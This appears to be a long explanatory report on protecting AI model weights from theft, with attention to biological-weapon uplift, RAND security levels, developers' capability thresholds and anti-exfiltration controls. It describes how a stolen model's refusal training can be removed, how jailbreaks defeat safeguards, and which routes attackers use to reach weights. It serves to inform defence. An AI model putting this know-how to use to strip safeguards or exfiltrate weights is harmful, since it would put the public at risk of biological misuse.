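# Protecting AI model weights and dangerous biological capabilities from theft and leakage

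## What is being protected, and what does a thief gain?

Model weight security is the part of computer security that aims to keep a trained AI model in the hands of the organisation that trained it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model and alter it. For most of the field's history, developers guarded that file for commercial reasons. Since 2025 they have had a second reason, which is that some models may be able to help a person with little scientific training make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts worked on, describes how several large developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could give such help. Most of those safeguards run on the developer's own machines,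 so anyone who runs a stolen or leaked copy of the model elsewhere can avoid them.

### A costly file that is cheap to copy

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights, on thousands of specialised chips, until the predictions are good. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who singled out the weights because they embody the computing power, the collected and cleaned data and the improvements in algorithms that went into the model. For a leading model, these inputs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

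Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop. Nevo and colleagues wrote that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, goes further and calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". The more careful claim is better, because a thief also needs chips with enough memory, software that fits the model's design, and somebody able to put the pieces together. These requirements shut out some amateurs, but they would hardly slow a government or a well-funded criminal group.

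*Certified Safe* describes the weights as effectively one file somewhere in the developer's lab. That is reasonably accurate on the day training ends (and a thief can take the model then, before any customer has used it), but the copies soon multiply. Training clusters save the weights at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers take copies to test and adjust. Once the model is on sale, the inference servers that answer customers need the full set of weights in memory, and a popular model runs on a great many of them. Some of those machines belong to a cloud company, whose staff and suppliers then become a security risk too. The file's size helps the defender a little. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits how fast data can leave its protected networks (an egress limit), so that copying something so large would be slow and conspicuous.

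### Models that advise and models that design

Discussions of biological risk concern two kinds of model. A general language model works with text and could give a would-be attacker advice. It can gather and explain scattered information, plan a series of steps, and suggest why an experiment failed, which used to require an experienced colleague. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did better than 94% of the specialists tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

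A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. It might predict what a protein does or design a new sequence with a desired property. Researchers have already used one to generate the genome of a substantially modified virus, which infects bacteria, not people. Such designs often fail, and someone has to make and test them, so biological tools seem most useful to people who already have a laboratory and the skills to use it, and language models to people who don't. Specialists still disagree about which group gains more from AI overall. The distinction is also becoming less clear, because language models can now operate biological tools for a user, and there is little research on how much that helps novices. Theft is a larger concern for language models, since developers have already published the weights of most biological tools.

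Researchers usually measure how much either kind of model would help by its uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means, typically an internet search. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, and treaties and national laws restrict some related experiments, so they use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing a low-risk bacterium. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants, who may have been unrepresentative, and they tested models that are now long out of date. Bengio and colleagues describe a later study that found substantial uplift over the internet alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Its participants used models without the relevant safeguards, which is roughly how a thief would have them.

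Sceptics reply that the main obstacles are obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out difficult procedures by hand, not getting advice. They add that a good score on a stand-in task does not show that a novice could overcome these obstacles. The objection is strong, and no public evidence has settled it. Developers have mostly taken precautions in case models do help novices. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, its name for a stronger set of protections, it said that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

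### What stays behind when the weights leave

When a customer uses a model over the internet, several layers of protection guard against misuse. Through refusal training, the developer teaches the model itself to turn down dangerous requests. Classifier guards, which are separate models, read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trains its guards on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Slower monitoring adds another layer, in which further classifiers review past traffic, outside testers earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, and partner organisations share intelligence about threats. A developer that spots a dangerous user can close the account.

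All of these layers fail some of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that one public exercise gathered more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' rules. But when one layer fails, the others can still limit the harm. A person who gets a dangerous answer past the guards still leaves a record of it, may lose the account the next day, and gives the developer an example for training a better guard. Anthropic describes its own system as a cycle of blocking, detecting and repairing.

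Someone who steals a model's weights gets only what is in the file. The classifier guards, monitoring and account system are separate software that stays on the developer's servers. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but it offers little protection once a thief controls the model, because further training can undo it. Researchers have shown this many times on models whose weights are public. A thief who can run a large model, or has access to someone who can, could probably remove the refusal training too.

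If the developer removes hazardous biological material from the training data, the model never learns it and the stolen file does not contain it, which makes this protection harder for a thief to strip out than others. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training, although it may also remove some useful knowledge. Attempts to make a finished model forget, which researchers call unlearning, have so far been hard to make robust. Filtering is therefore more useful to a developer the more it doubts its own security.

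Someone who steals a model gains more than a subscriber who pays a monthly fee to use it. The subscriber gets answers one at a time while the developer monitors their use, and each failed attempt to get a dangerous answer is another chance of being caught. The holder of a stolen copy can try as often as they like, in private, and can train the model to be better at what its developer tried to suppress. Bengio and colleagues add that such a person has none of the legal, commercial or reputational worries that push a company towards caution.

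A developer that finds a serious flaw in a hosted model can repair or withdraw it for every user at once, but it cannot repair or recall a stolen copy. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later they were circulating on public file-sharing networks. Websites can take down public copies, which deters casual users but does nothing about copies on private disks. The thief may also sell the file, publish it, or lose it to another thief. A model stolen for commercial or military reasons could therefore end up being misused by someone who has no connection to the original thief and quite different aims.

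### Why biology makes the loss worse

Much of this would also apply to a stolen model that was good at hacking or fraud. Biology differs, first, in how much harm is possible. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after release without further effort from whoever released it, so a small group could in principle cause deaths on the scale of a pandemic.

The defences are also slow, because an infection has no remedy comparable to those for a cyberattack. A software company can often write and distribute a repair for a security flaw within days, and a victim with good backups can rebuild a ruined network. The Covid-19 vaccine effort was by far the fastest in history, but the first member of the public to receive a tested vaccine got it in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome and after more than 1.5 million recorded deaths. Bengio and colleagues list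 measures a society can take in the meantime, including early-detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine and stockpiles of medicines. They judge efforts to build resilience against AI risks in general to be uneven and largely untested.

Theft can also remove an early warning. With a hosted model, the earliest sign of a plot might be a conversation that a classifier flags while the user is still only asking questions. A stolen copy gives no such sign, so the next chance to detect the plot might come when the plotter orders synthetic DNA and the supplier screens the order against known dangerous sequences. If the supplier does not screen the order, or the screening fails, the first evidence may be people falling ill.

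Someone with a stolen model would still face the practical barriers that sceptics point to, and no public study gives a credible probability that a theft would lead to an outbreak. The argument for strong protection rests on how severe the worst outcome could be and on the fact that a theft cannot be undone. It is weaker for a model that turns out to provide little uplift.

### The public record of theft

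According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. Intruders had broken into other systems at AI companies, such as Microsoft's email systems.

One candidate since then is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that in the first breach somebody used internal credentials to enter customers' accounts, and that the company later found the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of them. In the second, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, the intruders broke into an outside cloud provider and from there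 reached Fireworks' development machines. A Chinese-language account by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specifies that the data the intruders reached included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

If that is accurate, criminals did get at model weights, but this is still very different from the theft of a leading developer's model. The reports do not identify the models or suggest that any of them had dangerous biological abilities. Fireworks' business includes serving open-weight models, which anyone may download, so the unfinished models could easily have been customers' adaptations of public files. The intruders seem to have wanted money. Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of crime in which gangs steal access to hosted models and resell it, which Greig says has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day. The entry through a cloud provider matters most to developers,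 because leading models are also kept on rented machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concerns another company that stores models for others, though much of what it stores is already public.

Governments have paid more attention to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and does not require the weights. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of using it to copy abilities from Claude, GPT and other models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

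Such a short record is some evidence that few models have been stolen by thieves who would publish or sell them, since a leading closed model circulating on the internet would be hard to miss, as LLaMA was. It is much weaker evidence against theft by a government that wanted to use a model quietly. Copying leaves the original in place, so a victim without good monitoring may never notice, and one that does notice has commercial and sometimes national-security reasons to keep silent. Even a victim that is looking can take a while to discover what happened. Fireworks' notice of 9 October, by 杨's account, mentioned access to internal keys and no sign that model data had leaked, and the unfinished weights came up only a month later, after an outside security firm had investigated.

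Developers also lack a good way to tell one another about breaches. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked better sharing of information about incidents second in importance among the measures they considered. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, which is a reason to treat its recommendations with care, but asking victims to report breaches does not obviously help those companies sell anything. Until such reporting exists, outsiders will mostly learn of a theft when the victim chooses to announce it or the thief is careless.

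## How much security does a dangerous biological capability call for?

A developer has to decide whom it wants to keep out before it can decide how well to guard a model. Defences that would stop a hobbyist would barely slow an intelligence agency, and each increase in protection costs money and makes researchers' work more awkward. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both express at least some of their security targets on a five-step scale that Sella Nevo and five colleagues devised (RAND, 2024).

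### Five grades of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, information security industry specialists and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. With their help, it sorted attackers into five grades by money, skill, staff and existing access. Each grade can do everything the grades below it can do. A system at a given security level (SL) would probably stop attackers of the matching grade.

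| Level | Attack the system should stop | Who might carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack everyone at once |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks, made with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups with no special interest in this victim |
| SL3 | Attacks by organised criminals and by insiders | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
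| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most powerful states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

The same intelligence agency can appear at SL4 and at SL5, depending on how badly it wants the model. To choose between the two levels, a developer therefore has to consider who might attack it and guess how valuable they think its model is. That value rises as models improve. RAND is more cautious about SL5 than SL4. It expects an SL4 system to stop most SL4 attacks, but writes only that someone could "plausibly" claim the same for an SL5 system facing SL5 attacks. In 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach SL5.

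RAND also listed 38 routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing genuine credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main defences, attacks specific to AI, unusual kinds of access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. The experts then estimated, from 1 to 5, how likely each grade of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation by each route against an average technology company. If a route scored above 1 for some grade, RAND put the countermeasure to it into the security level meant to stop that grade. Eight of the 38 routes were infeasible for the three lower grades but feasible for one or both of the top two, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

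Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent software security might still lose its model through a bribed contractor or an extra copy left in a less protected place. If an attacker finds the gap, a system that meets most of the SL4 measures may be no harder to steal from than an SL2 system.

### Why a level is not a certificate

Nobody can test a security level the way a fire door is tested, by exposing it to a standard fire for a measured time. RAND listed measures for each level, but it offered the lists as experts' estimate of the minimum and stated that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still be breached by a criminal group using an unexpected method. It could also reach SL3's goal through other measures.

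The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company that announces it has reached SL4 is therefore taking a position on a question the experts have not settled.

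RAND gives several reasons to suspect that its estimates understate attackers' chances of success. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed knew of state operations that had never become public, so counting only publicly known attacks will undercount the sophisticated ones. Each score also describes only a single operation. If one operation had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and a valuable model may attract many attempts.

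RAND was explicit that its security levels link measures to likely results and do not set a target. Developers have had to decide for themselves how much security each model needs.

### The thresholds on paper

Most leading developers now publish capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known kinds of weapon, and a model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and the rare specialists needed to develop them. This version of the policy dates from July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

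OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair, called High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how it complies with new laws, and kept the older framework as the foundation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the current version may not last much longer.

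Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own frameworks. Their entries below describe versions from 2025 and may be out of date, because companies revise these documents often.

| Developer and threshold | Biological ability that triggers it | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with catastrophic potential | ASL-3 or better. Recommends that all developers guard against opportunistic theft |
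| Anthropic, CB-2 (July 2026) | Replaces the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon | At least as strong as ASL-3. Recommends roughly SL4 for all developers |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | OpenAI's own "High" standard, with no RAND level |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | Not yet specified. OpenAI would halt development until it had a standard |
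| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 (September 2025) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Roughly SL2 |
| Meta, High and Critical (February 2025) | High: significant help towards a catastrophic scenario. Critical: the model would uniquely enable one | Access for a core team (High) or a few experts (Critical), with protection against hacking |
| xAI (August 2025) | No capability level. xAI measures how often the model answers forbidden questions | Enough to stop a motivated attacker who is not a state |

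The developers broadly agree that the threat is a person or small group that could not make a weapon without help, but they disagree about how much protection this calls for. By RAND's definitions, Google DeepMind's SL2 target does not cover crime syndicates, terrorist organisations or insiders. xAI's target covers at least the first two. OpenAI and Meta do not place themselves on RAND's scale, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether their plans are stricter or laxer than the others.

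Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 differ despite their similar names. SL3 covers insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider a state has recruited or coerced, from ASL-3's security standard.

At CB-2, Anthropic plans to do less by itself than it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt security of roughly SL4, strong enough that even a well-funded group could not do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. It
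 promises that its own protection will be at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider range of uses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the ASL-3 minimum as something Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do. Anthropic explains the gap by arguing that a company that stopped to build expensive defences would merely hand the lead to less careful ones. That may be right about who should bear the cost, but it gives no reason to think that ASL-3 would be enough.

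The thresholds are also loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. The scores cover what companies promise, not what they do, and most of the frameworks are newer than the industries the criteria come from. Still, the vagueness matters. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

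### How a developer tests a threshold

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which two groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had the model without its safeguards. Graders gave the control group's plans an average score of 25% and the other group's plans 63%.

Anthropic expressed the uplift as the first score divided by the second, which came to 2.53 before rounding. It had set 2.8 as the threshold, so the model fell short. But this ratio is sensitive to the control group's score. Had the controls averaged 22.5%, a drop of two and a half points, the same performance with the model would have given exactly 2.8. With the controls at 25%, the model group would have needed 70% to reach the threshold. Differences of that size can easily arise from chance in who is in which group.

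Every participant still made critical errors. A plan that gets nine of ten necessary steps right can earn a high score, but it would fail. The trial showed that the model made people much better at planning, but not whether any of them could have succeeded. It did not test laboratory skill, which sceptics regard as the harder part.

By September 2026 Anthropic was using a wider set of tests, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Both have the same weights. The public can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on biology, and vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic tested some versions with the safeguards trained out, so that refusals would not hide the model's knowledge.

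The model did very well on the tests for CB-1. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1, and it treated the model as if it had.

For CB-2, specialists worked with the model on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. Reviewers complained that its original ideas were weak and its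 judgement was poor. They also complained that some of its numbers were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten.

A defensive exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted the organisers' interpretation that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

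Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, this is some evidence that the model was close to it. The evidence is limited because there were only five teams, the work was entirely on paper, and the specialists had doctorates in the right field but were not among the few hundred leading experts CB-2 refers to. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed this decision, noted that it depended heavily on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are probably the most realistic available, but they rely on small panels. When a panel of three chemists produces one rating of 0 and two much higher ones, the results cannot be used to locate a threshold with any precision.

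### Protection without proof

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 even though the trial result, 2.53, was below the threshold of 2.8. The decision makes sense under a rule Anthropic had adopted in October 2024, which required it to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold instead of waiting for the model to fail a fixed test. A result this close to the threshold is weak evidence that the model was far enough below it.

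There are two good reasons to place the burden of proof there. Unnecessary protection is expensive and inconvenient, but a developer can relax it later, whereas it cannot undo a theft. RAND also warned that some measures at the higher levels could take years to put in place, so a company that starts only when it has proof will be guarding its new model with the security it built for the previous one.

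OpenAI has reasoned similarly about hacking. In August 2026, it made a public announcement because it could not rule out that a coming model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

Precautionary limits on what a model will answer also affect legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* recounts that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Students and scientists with harmless questions were blocked too. Stronger security for the weights, by contrast, mainly inconveniences the developer's own staff, and customers rarely notice it.

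It is therefore odd that Anthropic's precautions at CB-2 are mostly restrictions on the model's answers, which do nothing to prevent theft. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the wider biological restrictions it had chosen for Mythos 5, though it judged that neither model had crossed the threshold. It has not announced a matching move towards SL4, and its policy does not require one.

An article on gentic.news argues more broadly that gaps in measurement lead companies to conclude that a capability threshold has not been crossed. If the evidence is always too thin to show that a model can replace a leading specialist, a developer can keep reporting that it cannot. The article proposes intermediate warning levels, so that protection would increase with uncertainty. Anthropic's extra restrictions on Mythos are an informal version of this for hosted use, but outsiders cannot predict when Anthropic will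 apply such restrictions.

### The changing definition of a novel weapon

Anthropic has changed its upper biological threshold repeatedly. In March 2025, according to its change log, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By February 2026 the concern had widened to moderately resourced groups in general, including teams with expert backing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, described the concern as such groups making novel weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as Covid-19.

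The present wording took effect on 26 May 2026. A model crosses CB-2 if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The model crosses the threshold only if it would enable this team to complete the entire process, from design to use. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a developer cannot excuse a new model by arguing that last year's was nearly as helpful.

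Anthropic explained the change only by saying that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes in companies' terms, notes that Anthropic presents the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. The new wording has some merit, because "moderately resourced" could mean almost anything, while evaluators can at least ask a panel whether a model performs like a leading specialist. The new threshold is also stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of Covid-19, while the February text referred to much worse consequences.

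In another respect, the new wording seems easier for a model to stay below, because replacing the person a capable team most needs is a higher bar than giving that team significant help. In February, Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 on the stated ground that it could not yet give uplift to already well-resourced actors who wanted to produce novel weapons. A few months later, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 under the new wording and wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic did not specify there whether the uplift extended to novel weapons, so the two statements do not prove that Mythos 5 would have failed the February test, but they make it hard to regard the change in wording as only a clarification.

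The timing adds to the suspicion. The new definition came into force two days before Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 and not long before Mythos 5. This is consistent with Anthropic bending its rules to fit its products, but also with it discovering, when testing a stronger model, that the old rule was too vague to apply. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi sums up the revised definitions in the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". Stelling and colleagues, who wrote before this change, had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argued that outsiders need a public record with reasons to tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them. Anthropic does keep such a record, but it gives only one phrase of explanation for the change to its highest weapons threshold.

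### Criminals only, or states too?

The thresholds assume that a developer should worry about theft by criminals if its model mainly helps novices, and about theft by spies once the model can help experts. Anthropic defended a version of this reasoning when it narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025. It argued that the danger at the lower threshold comes from large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights anyway.

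The argument is strong because the risk from novices depends roughly on how many malicious people have access, multiplied by each one's chance of success. A jailbreak that spreads online might give thousands of them access, while an intelligence agency that steals a model and keeps it on its own computers gives them none. A government with a working weapons programme also already employs people who know what a beginner would learn from the model.

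But this argument holds only if the stolen copy stays with the agency that took it. Intelligence agencies lose secrets too, and RAND's examples of serious breaches include several American ones. If the agency loses the model, or passes it to an ally or a proxy, novices may get it. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this would happen, but the possibility means that a model dangerous only in the hands of novices may still need some protection from states.

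States may also want the model to develop their own weapons. In explaining its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic cited the American intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It said access to the raw capabilities of leading models could speed these programmes up. In September 2026, the company blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. These users already had scientific expertise, but the case does not establish that a state was involved or that anyone was building a weapon.

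The 2026 tests suggest a reason why trained people might gain more than the novice-based thresholds imply. Anthropic's reviewers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes into their plans. If the model confidently gave a wrong quantity, the error could ruin a beginner's project but take a specialist only ten minutes to fix. If this pattern holds more widely, the same stolen weights are more useful to a competent team than to the amateur whom CB-1 describes.

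The best argument against requiring this much security is the burden it puts on developers. SL4 requires a developer to restrict its own researchers, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would do this. If only one company adopted them, a state could steal a similar model from a rival. Anthropic allows for something like this in its recommendations, which base the security needed at CB-2 on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by credible common rules. This is a sensible way to set a target for an industry, but it offers little reassurance now, because no such rules bind any of the states most able to steal a model.

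SL3 is a reasonable minimum for a model that helps only novices, provided its protections against insiders are kept in full. SL2 is hard to justify because, by definition, it does not protect against the terrorist organisations that would have most use for such a model. The case for SL4 depends on how likely a copy stolen by a state is to spread, and there is little evidence on that. The case is better for the strongest models of 2026, because they no longer help only novices. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. A developer with such a model has reason to start building defences against states before any panel agrees that the model has crossed CB-2.

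## Which controls keep weights from criminals and ordinary insiders?

A criminal who wants a model's weights has to get into the developer's systems, reach the machines that hold the file, and move it out before anyone stops the transfer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the threats in roughly that order, starting with four ways in (employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion and cloud systems), followed by the widening of limited access into broader access, and then exfiltration. The controls at about SL3 put obstacles at each stage, so a criminal who gets past one still faces others.

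Anthropic counted more than 100 controls in its ASL-3 programme in May 2025. In its February 2026 risk report, it singled out ten: egress limits, two-party authorisation, allowlisting of software, hardware security keys, device authorisation, restrictions on storage location, hourly re-authentication, network segmentation, central monitoring, and rules about which networks a request may come from. Its April report lists the same ten. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the August report does too, and that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying the six. The redactions are understandable, since the caveats could help an attacker. The lists are good evidence of which controls Anthropic thinks worth having, but the redactions make them weak evidence of how completely it has applied them.

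Anthropic distinguishes ordinary, or "basic", insiders from sophisticated ones by their access, regardless of their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process weights and cannot request it. All other staff count as sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 does not cover. ASL-3 therefore covers a skilled hacker in the finance department but not an unskilled engineer who can request an hour's access to the weights. A developer aiming for RAND's SL3 has to protect against that engineer too.

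### Knowing where the copies are

A security team can't protect a copy of the weights that it has forgotten. An inventory records where each copy is, its version, who is responsible for it and when it should be deleted. This guards mainly against neglect, such as a partly trained version that a researcher saved for a comparison on a machine whose permissions nobody has checked since. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to move the files back into data centres.

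Copies held by other organisations belong in the inventory too. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Large developers have many outside copies to track. Anthropic, for example, sold Claude Opus 4.6 through three cloud companies' platforms as well as its own service.

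An inventory mostly means housekeeping for researchers, who have to register copies, justify keeping old ones, and sometimes delete a version they would have liked to return to.

Software can restrict weights to the storage locations listed in the inventory. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy tools to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. This prevents mistakes, such as an engineer picking the wrong destination, and hinders an insider who wants a private copy. However, before a researcher can share a model with a colleague on another project or an outside tester, somebody has to prepare an approved place for it.

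A developer can also reduce the number of people who need to copy the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require the ability to read its full weights. Someone testing whether a model gives dangerous answers, for example, only needs to send it questions and see the replies. RAND's SL3 measures therefore include interfaces that let staff use the weights but resist copying. Anthropic's ten controls do not include such interfaces, although this measure would do the most to prevent theft by an engineer with legitimate access. The burden would fall on people who study or alter the weights directly, because they would have to use more limited tools or justify broader access.

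### Making a stolen login useless

Many break-ins begin with an employee's login. A hardware security key, a small device that the employee plugs in or taps, prevents an attacker from logging in with a password alone. The key is tied to the real website's address, so it will not complete a login on a fake page even if the employee types a password there. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. Staff have to carry the key, and occasionally someone leaves it at home and loses a morning's work.

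The key identifies the person signing in, and device authorisation checks the computer they are using. Only machines that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can sign in to systems containing weights. This prevents an employee from signing in on, for instance, a home computer that may be infected with malware from downloaded games. Staff therefore cannot use their own equipment to reach these systems, even when a work laptop breaks.

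After someone signs in, their computer keeps a temporary token so they don't have to sign in again at every click. A thief who copies the token may be able to skip the sign-in. Anthropic therefore makes its privileged cloud accounts re-authenticate every hour, which limits how long a stolen token stays useful. It also rejects requests to sensitive systems that come from outside approved networks, so a stolen token should not work from the thief's own computers.

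Signing in eight or nine times a day is irritating but takes little time. Long computing jobs are a bigger difficulty, because a training run lasts for weeks and cannot stop every hour for a person to tap a key. It has to run under an automated account, and those accounts need their own limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a hardening campaign that began in April 2026, in which the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

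An allowlist protects an approved machine by blocking every program that the security team has not approved in advance, whereas ordinary antivirus software blocks only programs it recognises as harmful. If an employee opens an infected attachment, it may do no harm because the malware cannot start. Anthropic claims only that its allowlist and other device software block less sophisticated malware, which is a sensible claim for a control aimed at criminals. Allowlisting probably disrupts daily work more than any other control on staff computers, because AI researchers constantly try new tools. If approval takes three days, they will press for exceptions, so a developer needs enough staff to approve tools quickly, or the list of exceptions will grow.

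### Dividing the network

Segmentation divides a company's systems into zones and controls what passes between them, to limit how far a break-in can spread. If an intruder takes over a recruiter's laptop, there should be no route from it to the machines that hold the weights. Segmentation restricts the kind of movement that occurred in the second Fireworks AI breach, which spread from a cloud provider to the company's own machines.

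The divisions tend to decay, because engineers open new connections to get their work done and seldom remember to close them. Anthropic automatically tests some changes to its infrastructure code to confirm that machines that should be unable to exchange traffic still can't. During the 2026 campaign, it also began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, so that a program isn't trusted merely for being inside the network. Engineers notice these controls when a tool that used to reach everything needs permission to cross each division, and when they spend an afternoon tracing a fault to a missing permission.

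### Asking a second person

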